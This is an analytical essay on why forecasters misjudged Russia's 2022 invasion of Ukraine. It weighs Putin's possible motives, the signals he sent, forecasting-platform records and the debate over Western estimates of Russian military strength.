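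The way Russia attacked also suggests that it expected little resistance. Chatham House found that Russia held back from further destructive attacks on communications and other infrastructure because it assumed that Ukraine would fall without a fight. Ukraine then used its working phone networks and power supply to coordinate its defence. Russia would have had good reason to destroy both if it had expected millions of people to resist. On the first day of the invasion, according to the Taipei Times, Putin told Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, that the war would be over "in a few weeks". He may only have been reassuring a guest, but the remark is consistent with the way his army attacked.

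### What Putin's spies and advisers told him

Piotr Krawczyk's agency in Poland assumed that Russia's spies would tell Putin that Ukrainians would not welcome his troops. This was also a kind of mirror-imaging, because the agency expected Russian intelligence to work as Polish intelligence was supposed to.

A RUSI report on Russia's covert operations found that Russian services had a "systemic problem" of exaggerating successes and hiding weaknesses from their superiors, according to the Washington Post's *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness* (2023). For instance, the services had claimed that their network of agents in Ukraine would actively support an invasion.

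Former FSB officers gave a similar account in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IStories* (2022). They said that people hoping to return to Ukraine and take up positions there had made up stories to look useful and get money, and had fed them to Sergei Beseda, who ran the FSB branch responsible for the country. They also said the agencies were afraid to tell Putin the truth. Officers have an obvious motive to blame others after a failure, but the RUSI findings are consistent with their account.

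Putin heard some objections. The BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts* reports RUSI's finding that the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service asked him to delay the invasion because the service needed more time, and that Putin refused. A source close to Dmitry Kozak said that Kozak told Putin off camera at the televised security council meeting on 21 February that invading Ukraine would be a disaster, and that he kept arguing with Putin after the meeting ended. Kozak still did not know whether Putin planned a limited operation or a full-scale war.

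These objections came late, and a request for more time is much weaker than a warning that the plan will fail. But Burns had personally warned Putin of the consequences in November. Bad reports from Putin's spies therefore can't be the whole explanation, because he also seems to have dismissed warnings that reached him.

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, two American political scientists, take a very different view in UnHerd's *The Russian invasion was a rational act* (2023), an extract from their book *How States Think*. They argue that a decision can be rational even if it fails or is immoral. They call a state's policy rational if its leaders rely on a credible theory of how the world works and reach their decision through "robust and uninhibited debate". They think Russia met both conditions, because its leaders feared a shift in the balance of power towards the West and Putin consulted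 his advisers.

Their evidence that a debate took place is thin. They quote Lavrov, who said that Russia's decision-making mechanism was "fully employed", but two well-connected Russian sources told the Taipei Times that Lavrov himself had not known about the plan. They also cite a 2008 memo in which Burns, then the ambassador in Moscow, reported that the whole Russian elite opposed NATO membership for Ukraine. This shows that Putin's advisers shared his view of the threat, not that they debated whether to march on Kyiv.

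Another account of the RUSI research, Euromaidan Press' *Russia had a secret plan* (2022), attributes the plan mainly to the special services and a small group of officials led by Putin. Mearsheimer and Rosato accept that only a handful of like-minded people made the final decision, but say this is common in a crisis. However, they call Britain's policy towards Nazi Germany in 1938 non-rational partly because Neville Chamberlain shut down meaningful debate, and by that standard Putin's decision should also count as non-rational.

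A review in Lawfare notes that Mearsheimer and Rosato use their own definition of rationality to show that most states are rational. Much of the argument about Putin is also about how to define rationality. His choice probably followed from his beliefs and goals, as the simplest definition requires. It is much less clear that he had tested those beliefs properly. The simplest definition matters most to a forecaster, because someone who knows a leader's beliefs can still predict his actions even if he has tested those beliefs badly.

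### Whether anyone in Russia could stop him

Tuncdogan thinks analysts also misjudged how much invading would hurt Putin himself. Many treated Russia as a typical state, where a leader must keep a group of important insiders on his side. This idea comes from selectorate theory, which calls the group the leader's "winning coalition". In a dictatorship, it may consist of security chiefs, rich businessmen and regional bosses. They usually dislike big risks because they could lose their places in it if things change.

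A new leader depends heavily on the elites who could remove him, but Putin had been in control for more than two decades. He had replaced many of them with loyalists and made it hard for the rest to organise against him. So a disastrous war could do Russia great harm without driving Putin from office. Russia's nuclear weapons also made it unrealistic for another country to remove him by force.

In the earlier example, suppose failure is still a loss of 100 for Russia but a loss of only 20 for Putin personally. If he cares only about his own position, he will invade at any chance of success above about 29%, instead of 67%. He needs much less optimism to invade, though a 20% chance of success is still too low.

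Tuncdogan thinks the loyalists who could not restrain Putin also flattered him, so his false optimism survived. He does not claim that Putin saw the costs clearly and accepted them, so his argument is compatible with Driedger and Polianskii's. His argument is also a reply to the claim that an invasion would threaten Putin's hold on power. Four years after the invasion, and after an estimated 400,000 Russian deaths, Putin was still fighting the war.

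The argument does not explain why Putin invaded in 2022, since he was already deeply entrenched in 2018 and 2021 and did not attack Kyiv then. Tuncdogan accepts that many long-serving leaders become more cautious. He recommends raising a risk estimate when a leader has been in power for a long time, but does not say by how much. Forecasters who followed his advice would also have raised their estimates for many countries that did not start wars.

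### Ideology, fear and emotion

Some commentators attributed the invasion to Putin's personality or his beliefs about Russia's greatness. The Russia expert Nina Khrushcheva wrote of his "ego-driven obsession" with restoring Russia's status, and a former British ambassador to Moscow called him an "unbalanced autocrat". Mearsheimer and Rosato quote these views to reject them.

An ideological goal does not make a decision irrational, because the leader may just value success much more than outsiders do. If Putin valued success at 400 instead of 50, with the rest of the example unchanged, he would break even at a 20% chance of success. He could then share the doubters' estimate of his chances and still think the invasion worth trying.

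Putin may also have feared what would happen if he waited. *Putin's Preventive War*, an article on the website of MIT's security studies programme, argues that his decision fits the logic of preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects the military balance to get worse. If Putin valued not invading at −40, because he expected to lose Ukraine to the West, he would attack at any chance of success above 40%. During the November call, he complained to Burns about an American warship in the Black Sea whose missiles could reach him within minutes. This fear explains the timing better than ideology does, since Putin had held similar views about Ukraine for years.

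Driedger and Polianskii accept that cost-benefit models may not capture emotion and similar motives. They mention prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. Putin may have felt that he was losing Ukraine and overvalued preventing it. He may also have acted out of anger, or because he thought invading was the proper response to what the West had done, whatever the results. They say there is not yet enough evidence to confirm or rule out these motives.

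### What evidence would decide between the explanations

Several of these explanations may be partly true, but they have different implications for what might have stopped Putin and what his private records should contain.

| Explanation | What might have stopped Putin | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced certainty | Convincing evidence that Ukraine would resist and the West would respond | Briefings that promised a quick, cheap victory |
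| Risk acceptance | Much worse odds or a smaller prize | Briefings that gave a serious chance of failure, which Putin accepted |
| Entrenchment | A real threat from insiders | Little concern about losing power if the war failed |
| Fear of a worsening balance | A credible limit on Ukraine's military ties with the West | Discussion of why waiting would be worse |
| Ideology | Very little short of control over Ukraine | Insistence on control, even at a high expected cost |
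| Anger or a sense of duty | Possibly nothing that changed the costs | A decision made before anyone had weighed the options |

The best evidence of whether the decision was irrational would be the last briefings Putin received before he gave the order and notes of what he said about them. The FSB's surveys show only what its researchers found, and someone may have removed the discouraging parts before the results reached him. Drafts from each level of the FSB would show whether that happened.

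Putin's behaviour after the first plan failed is weaker evidence. If he had invaded only because he expected to win with few losses, he had a reason to stop once he knew they would be heavy. He continued, which suggests that he valued control of Ukraine very highly or feared the consequences of admitting defeat. But leaders often find it harder to end a war than to avoid starting one, so his decision to continue does not show that he would have invaded in February 2022 if he had known how heavy the losses would be.

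Misplaced certainty is the explanation with the most direct evidence so far. Russia left its reserves where the West could freeze them and spared networks that Ukraine needed. A government that expected a long war and harsh sanctions would have had little reason to do either. The other explanations help show why Putin wanted to invade and why nobody stopped him, but the evidence for them is less direct.

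A forecaster in January 2022 did not have to know which explanation was right. Suppose she thought there was a 40% chance that Putin expected an easy victory, and that he would invade if he expected one and stay out otherwise. She should then have forecast a 40% chance of invasion, even if she was certain that it would be a disaster.

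## Whether Putin's words should have counted as evidence

Forecasters could read what Putin wrote and said, though they could not see the briefings he received. In April 2022 the superforecaster Robert de Neufville told 80,000 Hours that he thought people had not taken Putin's ideology very seriously, though Putin had been talking about it for years. He was describing discounted intent, or giving too little weight to what an actor says it wants or plans to do. But Putin and his officials also made many reassuring statements before the invasion, so forecasters still had to decide which statements to believe.

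### The July essay

In *On the Historical Unity of Russians and Ukrainians*, Putin (2021) wrote that he firmly believed the two nations were "one people". He argued that modern Ukraine was "entirely the product of the Soviet era" and stood largely on historically Russian land. He cited with approval the view that republics leaving the Soviet Union should have returned to the borders they had before joining it. He accused Western governments of turning Ukraine into an "anti-Russia" and warned that anyone who used Russia's "historical territories" against it would "destroy their own country".

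Putin did not call for an invasion, and a reader looking for reassurance could find some in what he wrote. He said there was still no alternative to the Minsk agreements, and he cited Germany and Austria as an example of close neighbours that remain sovereign. He ended by saying that Ukraine's future was "up to its citizens to decide".

In *Putin's article* (2021), published the next day, analysts at the Warsaw research institute OSW noticed a "thinly-veiled warning" that Moscow might use force, and suspected that it planned to destabilise Ukraine further in the coming months. But they called Putin's implied threat to Ukraine's borders "an empty, ostentatious gesture" because of the international situation at the time. In *Putin wrote his own history of Ukraine* (2021), for the German broadcaster DW, Eggert said more bluntly that Putin had denied Ukrainian sovereignty and threatened consequences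 over NATO. *Vladimir Putin Thinks in Terms of Empire* (2021), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, called Putin's way of thinking dangerous for all of Russia's neighbours.

The Taipei Times reported that the essay drew notice from the British and American governments, which later predicted the invasion, but that the withdrawal from Afghanistan soon took up their attention.

### The draft treaties

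On 17 December Russia published two draft treaties, two days after giving them to American diplomats. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty between The United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021) would have required Washington to keep every former Soviet state not already in NATO from joining, and to end its military cooperation with those states. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Agreement on measures to ensure the security of The Russian Federation* (2021) would have required NATO to stop all military activity in Ukraine and withdraw the forces it had sent to its newer members since May 1997. Neither draft required Russia to move its troops away from Ukraine.

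The ministry told TASS, a Russian state news agency, that it expected "serious talks". Most outside readers thought Moscow expected a refusal, but they disagreed about what it would do next. Jeffrey Edmonds, an analyst at the security think tank CNA, told the American broadcaster VOA that the drafts put "a very thin veneer of legitimacy" over a very probable invasion within a couple of months. The Russian commentator Lukyanov (2021), in *The West Is Unlikely to Accept Russia’s NATO Demands*, thought the Kremlin wanted to be able to say "we’re not to blame for what we do next". He expected Moscow to change the status quo on its own, but did not say how. SLDinfo's *Moscow’s Cold War Nostalgia* (2021) mentioned a more modest purpose, propaganda at home and abroad.

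OSW's *Russia’s blackmail of the West* (2021) concluded that the Kremlin had most likely decided to act unilaterally, possibly with military force. It described three kinds of attack on Ukraine and ranked a ground offensive from several directions as the least likely. It also said that Moscow would prefer to win concessions without a war.

Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, disagreed with those who saw the drafts as a ruse, telling VOA that they were "the actual, sincere Russian desires". He and Edmonds could both have been right, because a government can want what it asks for, expect to be refused, and plan to use force when it is. A forecaster who knew that the demands were sincere would still not have known whether Putin would fight for them.

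### The speech of 21 February

Putin's language in *Address by the President of the Russian Federation* (2022) was much harsher than in the essay. He called the country "Vladimir Lenin's Ukraine". He said Ukrainians had pulled down their Lenin statues and called it decommunisation, and he offered to show them what real decommunisation would mean. He described Ukraine as "a colony with a puppet regime" that might acquire nuclear weapons. He said Russia had "every right to respond" because the West had ignored his proposals, and added, "That is exactly what we will do." In closing lines quoted by ThePrint, he said Kyiv would be to blame for any further bloodshed.

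He also said that Western governments would impose sanctions "no matter what". If he believed this, the threat of sanctions, which many forecasters had relied on, could hardly deter him, because he expected sanctions even if he did not invade. But a bluffer would also want the West to think its sanctions were useless, and Russia had left much of its reserves where the West could freeze them.

The only decision Putin announced was to recognise the two separatist republics. ITV News' *Russia recognises breakaway Ukrainian regions* (2022) reported that Russia still insisted that evening that it had no intention of invading. Experts disagreed again in AFP's *Freeze or full invasion?*. Michael Kofman called the recognition the first step in what would probably be a large operation to change the government in Kyiv. Sam Greene's "best guess" was that Putin would stop at the existing front line.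 Dmitry Trenin, who ran the Carnegie Center in Moscow, wrote "no major war".

Some readers saw a wider aim before the full-scale invasion began. In The Moscow Times' *Rewriting History, Putin Pitches Russia as Defender of an Expanding Motherland* (2022), analysts saw a clear link between the essay and the speech, and many feared that Putin wanted far more than the two republics. *Madness Or Method?*, in Johnson's Russia List, included a similar observation that his complaints hinted at ambitions that recognising the republics "could hardly" satisfy.

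### The case for discounting words

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard theory of threats in the 1990s. War harms both sides, so there should usually be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. They may fail to find it because each leader knows better than his opponent how willing he is to fight, and has a reason to exaggerate that willingness. A threat that has no consequences for the leader who makes it and doesn't commit him to act is therefore poor evidence of his intentions, because he would make it whether or not he meant it.

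Talk can still be informative when the speaker wants the listener to understand him, and a government that wanted a deal would have good reason to reveal which of its terms mattered most. Putin did name priorities in his speech of 21 February, when he listed three core demands: an end to NATO expansion, no strike weapons near Russia's borders, and a return of NATO's forces in Europe to their 1997 positions. But he would negotiate only on all three together. *What does the Russian ultimatum to the West mean?* (Thom, 2021) quotes a deputy foreign minister as saying in December that the two drafts were not a menu from which the West could choose. An attacker who wanted a refusal could have presented extreme demands as a package, but so could a bluffer who was asking for more than he expected to get.

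Denying a planned invasion also committed Putin to nothing. A leader planning a surprise attack has to deny it, and one planning no attack will deny it truthfully. A leader about to invade also has the least reason to worry about being caught in a lie, since the invasion will ruin his reputation anyway. A denial that both kinds of leader are equally likely to make should not change a forecast.

Many of the officials who issued the denials probably believed them. Two Russian sources told the Taipei Times that Putin's longtime spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, did not know about the plan, just as Lavrov and Kozak did not. The CIA estimated that only a handful of officials outside the military knew the details until very late. A Western diplomat could have judged correctly that Lavrov was being honest and still have learned nothing about whether Russia would invade. To judge how strong a denial was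 as evidence, diplomats needed to find out whether the speaker would have known of a plan, which is much harder to tell from a conversation than whether he is lying.

The strongest reason for discounting Putin's threats was therefore also a reason for discounting his reassurances. It was inconsistent to dismiss his essay as rhetoric but trust his promise to Macron, and anyone who believed every threat while ignoring every denial also needed a reason for treating them differently.

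### Costly signals

Fearon described two ways a leader can make a threat more believable. He can sink costs by paying for something, such as a mobilisation, whether or not he later fights. He can also tie his hands by making it more painful to back down, for example with a public commitment that his own people will punish him for breaking.

Lukyanov argued that the drafts had limited Putin's options, because they demanded so much that Moscow would lose credibility if it accepted a refusal and waited for the next round of talks. This was a good reason to expect Moscow to act, but not necessarily to invade. Russian state media were already celebrating the recognition of the two republics as a victory, AFP reported, so Putin could probably have stopped there without much embarrassment at home.

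Russia could not recover what it spent on the build-up, but a bluffer may also be willing to spend a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each stage of a build-up costs Russia 4 and that the concessions it wants are worth 10. A bluffer will pay for another stage if he thinks it raises his chance of getting them by more than 40 percentage points. Putin could have been that optimistic in the autumn, since the spring build-up had won him a summit. After Washington and NATO rejected his main demands in writing, a bluffer should have been less willing to pay for more. The troops who arrived after that were therefore better evidence of an attack than those who arrived in November.

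An inexpensive sign can also be informative. Moving blood supplies costs less than moving tanks, but a bluffer gains nothing from it unless he expects the other side to notice. The table sorts the main military evidence by how a bluffer and an attacker would each have used it.

| Evidence | Use to a bluffer | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Troops and tanks near the border | They are the threat itself | Essential |
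| Field hospitals | They make an exercise look realistic, and large exercises often include them | Essential |
| Blood supplies | Only to convince an enemy who notices them | Essential, and only shortly before fighting |
| Reservist call-ups | A sign of seriousness, at some cost at home | Replacing losses and holding territory |
| Large stocks of ammunition and spare parts | Little beyond what an exercise would use | Essential for more than a few days of fighting |

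The blood, reservists and stocks, especially together, were better evidence of an attack than the troops and field hospitals, because a bluffer would have had to think of all three and consider each worth the trouble.

### Whether a bluff had to look like an attack

Rob Wiblin thinks nobody could tell a bluff from a real threat until Russian troops crossed the border. He is right about some of this evidence, because a determined bluffer can copy any visible sign of a real threat if he has the resources. The secret intelligence about Hostomel was an exception, but most forecasters did not have it.

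Analysts could, however, watch how Russia negotiated. In December, an analysis for Brookings (2021) listed parts of Russia's draft agreements that the West might discuss, such as a hotline, limits on military exercises and a ban on some missiles. According to the analysis, Putin's fear of American missiles in Ukraine "could prove easy to address", since there was no sign that Washington had ever considered putting them there. If Putin had been bluffing, he could have accepted a deal like this, declared victory and sent his troops home.

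In January it was still hard to tell whether Putin would invade. *After U.S.-Russia, NATO-Russia and OSCE Meetings, What Next?* (2022), published by the Stanford research centre CISAC after four days of meetings with Russian officials, left open whether the Kremlin wanted a real negotiation or a pretext for war.

By mid-February the evidence was clearer. The Taipei Times reports that when Biden telephoned Putin on 12 February, he found him "utterly uninterested" in offers to negotiate. Five days later, the Russian Foreign Ministry complained in its *Press release on submitting a written reaction to the US response* (2022) that Washington had not replied constructively to the basic elements of Russia's draft. In his speech of 21 February, Putin acknowledged that the Western replies contained some reasonable points but dismissed them as "matters of secondary importance". A bluffer might also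 have held out for a better offer, but not for long, because he could not keep his army in the field indefinitely.

Recognising the republics was stronger evidence than anything Putin said in the speech. The second Minsk agreement would have given Donetsk and Luhansk autonomy inside Ukraine. Clay Graubard explained to 80,000 Hours that this autonomy would have given them an effective veto over Ukraine joining NATO or the EU. Putin gave up that way of controlling the rest of the country when he recognised them as independent states. If he had stopped there, he would have had two small, damaged territories, and Ukraine would have been freer to move towards the West.

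This made Greene's and Trenin's forecasts harder to defend, though it was not proof, because Russia had recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia in 2008 and had not gone on to take its capital. The day after the speech, Oxford Analytica's *Full invasion may follow Russian moves on east Ukraine* (2022) inferred that Putin intended to invade and that sanctions would not deter him. It based both inferences on the planning behind the recognition.

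A bluff and an attack therefore looked much alike to the public in December, but not by 22 February.

### Whether taking the ideology seriously improved forecasts

OSW offers the best test, because its analysts published detailed readings of both the essay and the drafts. They recognised Putin's attachment to Russia's imperial past and the threat in what he wrote, but in July they called the threat empty, and in December they thought a broad ground offensive was the least likely kind of attack. Paying close attention to his words was therefore not enough to produce a good forecast of the full-scale invasion.

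Some of those who forecast the invasion better relied on evidence other than Putin's words. In the Belfer Center's *Russian Troops Near Ukraine’s Border*, a collection of short statements from Harvard experts in December 2021, Paul Kolbe described Russia as "poised to invade". He cited Putin's record, saying that Chechnya, Georgia, Crimea, Donbas and Syria had taught Putin "that force works". Calder Walton, in the same collection, did quote Putin on how the Soviet collapse had robbed Russia of its greatness. Walton thought Putin wanted to regain control of "traditional" Russian areas, but he made no forecast and said that only good intelligence could reveal Putin's intentions.

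Simon Saradzhyan listed three conditions for Putin to send troops abroad: an acute threat to Russia's vital interests as Putin saw them, a reasonable hope that force would succeed, and the lack of any less damaging option. In December 2021, he thought that Putin already saw such a threat and was coming to expect success, but still had other options. Putin's essay was good evidence of how threatened he felt. It gave forecasters almost no information about his chances of military success, and it could not show that diplomacy had failed, because the negotiations had not begun when he wrote it.

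De Neufville's experience is consistent with this. He began reading about Putin's ideology in February and came to think that Putin might really invade. But he was also noticing the blood supplies and the changes to the rules on conscripts, so we can't tell how much his reading influenced him.

The essay was also a less obvious warning at the time than it seems in hindsight, because Putin had spoken this way for years. The Independent reported that he referred to "the territories which now belong to Ukraine" during a televised phone-in in June 2017, more than four years before the full-scale invasion. Verfassungsblog's *Smothered by Russia's Brotherly Embrace* (2021) found "nothing new" in the essay's historical claims, which had been official truth in Soviet times. The draft treaties also had a predecessor, a European security treaty that Russia proposed in 2008 and the West turned down.

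Other leaders have made similar claims and threats without going to war, so someone who treated every such statement as a plan would have predicted many wars that never happened. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. China's Communist leaders have claimed Taiwan since 1949 and have not invaded it.

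The essay alone should therefore have changed forecasts only a little. Suppose a forecaster in July 2021 put the chance of a full-scale invasion within a year at 2%, and thought a leader planning one was twice as likely to publish such an essay as a leader who was not. Reading it should have raised her forecast to about 4%.

Putin's words were more useful for judging how large an attack would be. He complained about Ukraine's government, its ties to the West and its existence as a separate nation, and taking the rest of Donbas would have resolved none of these complaints. The forecaster in the earlier example gave some kind of attack a 60% chance in January, and thought that an attack, if it came, had a 25% chance of being aimed at Kyiv. If she had raised that 25% to 50% after reading the essay and the drafts, her forecast of a full-scale invasion would have doubled from 15% to 30%, even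 if she still put the chance of any attack at 60%.

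## Why many who expected the invasion expected a quick Russian victory

Forecasters who correctly expected an attack on Kyiv still had to judge whether Russia could take the city. Many of them, including officials in Washington, expected Putin's plan to work and thought the city could fall within days.

### The 72-hour forecast

The best-known forecast came from General Mark Milley, then the most senior officer in the American armed forces. Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours* cites several unnamed congressional sources who said Milley told lawmakers in closed-door briefings on 2 and 3 February 2022 that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion. He reportedly also said that 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian troops could die.

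The forecast became firmer as people repeated it. In May, Senator Angus King said officials had told senators explicitly that "Kyiv would fall in 3 days" and Ukraine in two weeks, though he may have been recalling other briefings. Carafano, in *Why Gen. Milley's Ukraine War Prediction Missed by a Mile*, wrote that Milley had expected the whole country to "fall in 72 hours". But the sources had said only that Kyiv "could" fall, which fits almost any probability, so nobody can score the forecast. The casualty figures suggest that Milley expected the Ukrainians to fight hard and lose. Fox News reported that by early April he was telling Congress the war could last "years".

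There is less evidence about what British officials expected. CSIS infers that agencies in other countries made errors comparable to the American ones, but it relies on testimony from American officials.

King made his complaint to Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. Berrier said the agencies had done "a great job". When King pressed him, he said, "we were really focused on the Russian forces at the time".

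The agencies' success in learning Russia's plans may have contributed to this error. American officials had believed since October 2021 that the Russians expected to take Kyiv within 72 hours, the same figure that Milley later gave Congress. Analysts who obtain a war plan also learn how long its planners think each step will take. Those estimates were excellent evidence of what Putin expected, but a poor guide to what would happen because the Russians had assumed that few Ukrainians would fight. American analysts may have reached the three-day figure independently rather than borrowing it from the Russians, since it is a natural round number.

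European analysts had made the opposite mistake. They saw that the Russian estimates were wrong and concluded that Putin would not act on them. Both groups needed to distinguish what Putin believed from the facts.

The Americans could have checked Russian expectations against their own experience of Ukraine. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion* says that American officers had worked with Ukrainian units for years but had no access to Russian ones. It adds that American agencies generally do not focus their analysis on friendly countries, and that analysts in Washington probably learned little from colleagues in Ukraine. Britain had a similar problem. According to CSIS, reports from British officers who trained Ukrainian troops went into a separate file on defence cooperation, and nobody passed them up to the people assessing how Ukraine would fight.

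### How the platforms' forecasts changed

Users of forecasting platforms also expected Kyiv to fall, at least after the invasion began. The table gives forecasts recorded in two Astral Codex Ten posts, *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* and *Mantic Monday 3/21/22*. The first two columns come from Metaculus and the third from the prediction market Polymarket.

| Date | Kyiv falls by 1 April | At least three of six big cities fall by 1 June | Zelenskyy still president on 22 April |
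|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | up to 90% | | |
| 28 February | 69% | 71% | about 40% |
| 14 March | 14% | 70% | 80% |
| 21 March | 2% | 53% | 85% |

Kyiv did not fall, so the 90% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored. The 69% forecast scores 0.48 and the 14% forecast scores 0.02. Polymarket's traders were even more pessimistic in the first days, when they gave Zelenskyy as little as a 12% chance of still being president in late April.

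In mid-February, forecasters gave Russia only about a 30% chance of taking Kyiv if it invaded. Their forecast could have risen to 90% simply because they learned on 24 February that the invasion was full-scale, without any change in their view of the two armies. For example, if they had thought in mid-February that a full-scale invasion would take Kyiv 90% of the time and a limited one never would, a 30% forecast would have meant they saw a one-in-three chance that an invasion would be full-scale.

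The later drop in the forecast was also partly due to the passage of time. A reader of *Mantic Monday* compared it to a forecast that a radioactive atom will decay by a certain date, which drops every day the atom doesn't decay. If Metaculus users had thought on 28 February that Kyiv had the same chance of falling each day it held out, their 69% forecast would have dropped to about 48% by 14 March just because less time remained. The rest of the drop, to 14%, reflects what they learned about the war.

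They seem to have applied that lesson mainly to Kyiv. The forecast for three of the six cities (Kyiv, Odesa, Lviv, Mariupol, Kharkiv and Kherson) hardly moved in those two weeks, although the Russian army's failure at the capital was a reason to think it might struggle elsewhere too. Russia had taken only Kherson and Mariupol by the deadline.

### Right about the invasion and wrong about the war

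In an Astral Codex Ten post at the end of February 2022, Scott Alexander graded several commentators and noticed that those who had been right about the invasion were often wrong about Ukrainian resistance, and vice versa.

Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist writer, foresaw the invasion and predicted that Ukrainian resistance would collapse within a week. Richard Hanania, an American political commentator, also expected a quick collapse. He put the chance of an invasion at 65% on 2 February, when the Metaculus forecast was 49%, and had raised it to 95% by 21 February. Luttwak, by contrast, had ridiculed the warnings but expected Ukraine to be hard to conquer.

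A few days into the war, Hanania explained that he had expected Ukraine to fall fairly easily because, like Afghanistan, it was an American client without a strong conventional army. In May 2021 he had given the Taliban a 55% chance of taking Kabul by the end of the year, reasoning that the Afghan government had been losing territory even with American support and would fall without it. The Taliban took Kabul in August. He later admitted that he was "probably overlearning from Afghanistan", and that Ukraine had held its own in Donbas for years. He had also argued that countries with low birth rates do not fight serious insurgencies, and afterwards suspected that this was motivated reasoning.

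Hanania's mistake about the war probably helped him forecast the invasion. He assumed that Putin was rational, and because he believed Ukrainians would not mount an insurgency, he saw one less reason for Putin to hesitate. He acknowledged that Putin "might have bought into the same logic".

Luttwak and Hanania had opposite views of the war, but both assumed that Putin would invade only if an invasion would succeed. Under this assumption, someone who thinks an invasion would fail will conclude that Putin won't try, while someone who expects him to invade has a reason to think he will succeed.

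A made-up example shows how much that assumption can change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks an easy Russian victory and a hard war are equally likely. If she assumes that Putin knows which it would be, and will invade only if it would be easy, she should give an invasion a 50% chance. Once he invades, she should be certain of an easy victory. Now suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that Putin expects an easy victory, regardless of which kind of war it would actually be. She should give an invasion an 80% chance, and if he invades, she should still think a hard war is as likely as an easy victory.

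The pattern has exceptions. Alexander thought Dmitri Alperovitch might be one, though Alperovitch had said little about how well Ukraine would resist. Mark Galeotti had doubted that Putin would invade but expected Russia to dominate the battlefield at first if he did, and he was wrong about both. Alexander also graded only a few commentators he happened to follow, too small a group to show how common the pattern was. But the American agencies fit the pattern, and their forecasts mattered much more.

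### What Cohen and O'Brien found

The military historians Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien published the most detailed criticism of the forecasts of the war, a CSIS study, in September 2024. They collected 181 publications from February 2015 to April 2022, mostly think-tank reports and articles in major media. They found that between 10 and 20 analysts dominated the field and agreed to a remarkable degree that Russia would win quickly.

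Some forecasts gave specific timescales. One analyst said Russia could devastate Ukraine's army in the east within 30 to 40 minutes. Another thought the conflict might be "basically over in a day or so". In November 2021, CSIS published a forecast that Russian forces would probably overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours".

Cohen and O'Brien think analysts relied too much on counting equipment and soldiers. Russia had about 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to 160. But it could not send its whole military into Ukraine. One of the most detailed pre-war estimates put the Russian strike force at no more than 100,000 troops, fewer than the roughly 150,000 in Ukraine's army alone.

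Russia could still outnumber the defenders in some places. In the foreword, the historian Hew Strachan says it never achieved a three-to-one local advantage, but Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner found that it had a 12-to-1 advantage north of Kyiv at the start of the invasion. So the overall shortage of troops cannot by itself explain why the attack on the capital failed.

Analysts also admired Russian military thinking and the reforms that followed Russia's clumsy war in Georgia. They treated the Zapad exercises as evidence of real ability, although the exercises were largely choreographed. They emphasised the campaign in Syria, where Russian aircraft flew about 9,000 missions. But Russia had sent few ground troops there, and its pilots had little experience of flying against working air defences, as a RAND commentary acknowledged in January 2022.

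Analysts who expected a quick Russian victory judged the two countries by different standards. They often cited corruption as a reason Ukraine would be weak, but either hardly mentioned it in Russia's armed forces or said that reforms had dealt with it. Yet The Economist had reported in 2020 that Russian prosecutors charged 2,800 military officials with corruption in one year. Analysts also counted Syria as valuable experience for Russia, but largely dismissed Ukraine's eight years of fighting in Donbas, which was much more like the war that followed.

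The biggest gap was in research on Ukraine. Cohen and O'Brien found fewer than five major think-tank reports on a possible war from Ukraine's side, and almost no analysts who called themselves Ukraine specialists. There was plenty to study, since by 2019 Ukraine had added five artillery brigades and had Europe's second-largest artillery force, after Russia's. Better use of a system called Kropyva had cut its artillery units' deployment time by 80%. Ukraine had also bought about 7,000 missiles for its new anti-tank systems.

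Many analysts imagined the war as a repeat of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, with devastating air strikes followed by a fast drive on the capital. They assumed that Russia could fight as the United States does, which was a different form of mirror-imaging. They mostly ruled out a successful conventional defence, then debated at length whether Ukrainians should fight on as guerrillas.

Cohen and O'Brien blame groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the way close-knit groups suppress doubts and overestimate their own judgement. Most of the leading analysts had studied political science and worked at think tanks. They cited one another, depended on a few senior figures for their careers, and often received money from the Pentagon, which had little reason to welcome a low estimate of Russian power. People with other backgrounds were sometimes more hopeful about Ukraine's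 chances. A footnote in the extracts reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation 4.4* (2024) names two, the lieutenant generals Ben Hodges and Mark Hertling.

The evidence for groupthink is weaker than the evidence that many prominent forecasts were wrong. Analysts could have agreed because they all used the same figures and lacked information about Ukraine. To show groupthink, Cohen and O'Brien would need examples of analysts who privately doubted a quick victory and kept quiet. They also do not say how many of their 181 sources predicted a quick victory, so readers largely have to trust that there was a consensus.

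### Whether the specialists really agreed

Bettina Renz, who studies the Russian military at the University of Nottingham, had already rejected much of this argument in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023). She was replying to articles that Cohen and O'Brien wrote in 2022, so she could not respond to the evidence in their later study.

Renz argues that politicians, generals and pundits, not specialists, created the image of an unstoppable Russian army. They had ignored Russia for years, and the easy seizure of Crimea shocked them into overestimating its army. Specialists tried to correct them. The Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll warned in 2016 that "now overestimation is the greater danger", and Keir Giles wrote in 2017 that Russia's forces were "neither invincible nor still broken". Renz says that none of the specialists who discussed an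 invasion in the winter of 2021–22 confidently predicted a Russian victory within days or weeks, and that they expected problems with supplies, command and morale.

She also doubts that better analysis would have produced an accurate forecast. Morale and leadership are hard to measure, especially in a closed country, and they matter more in some wars than in others. Russia's weaknesses had not stopped it from succeeding in Crimea and Syria. She accepts that Western experts underestimated Ukraine, but thinks it unfair to blame Russia specialists for a lack of Ukraine specialists.

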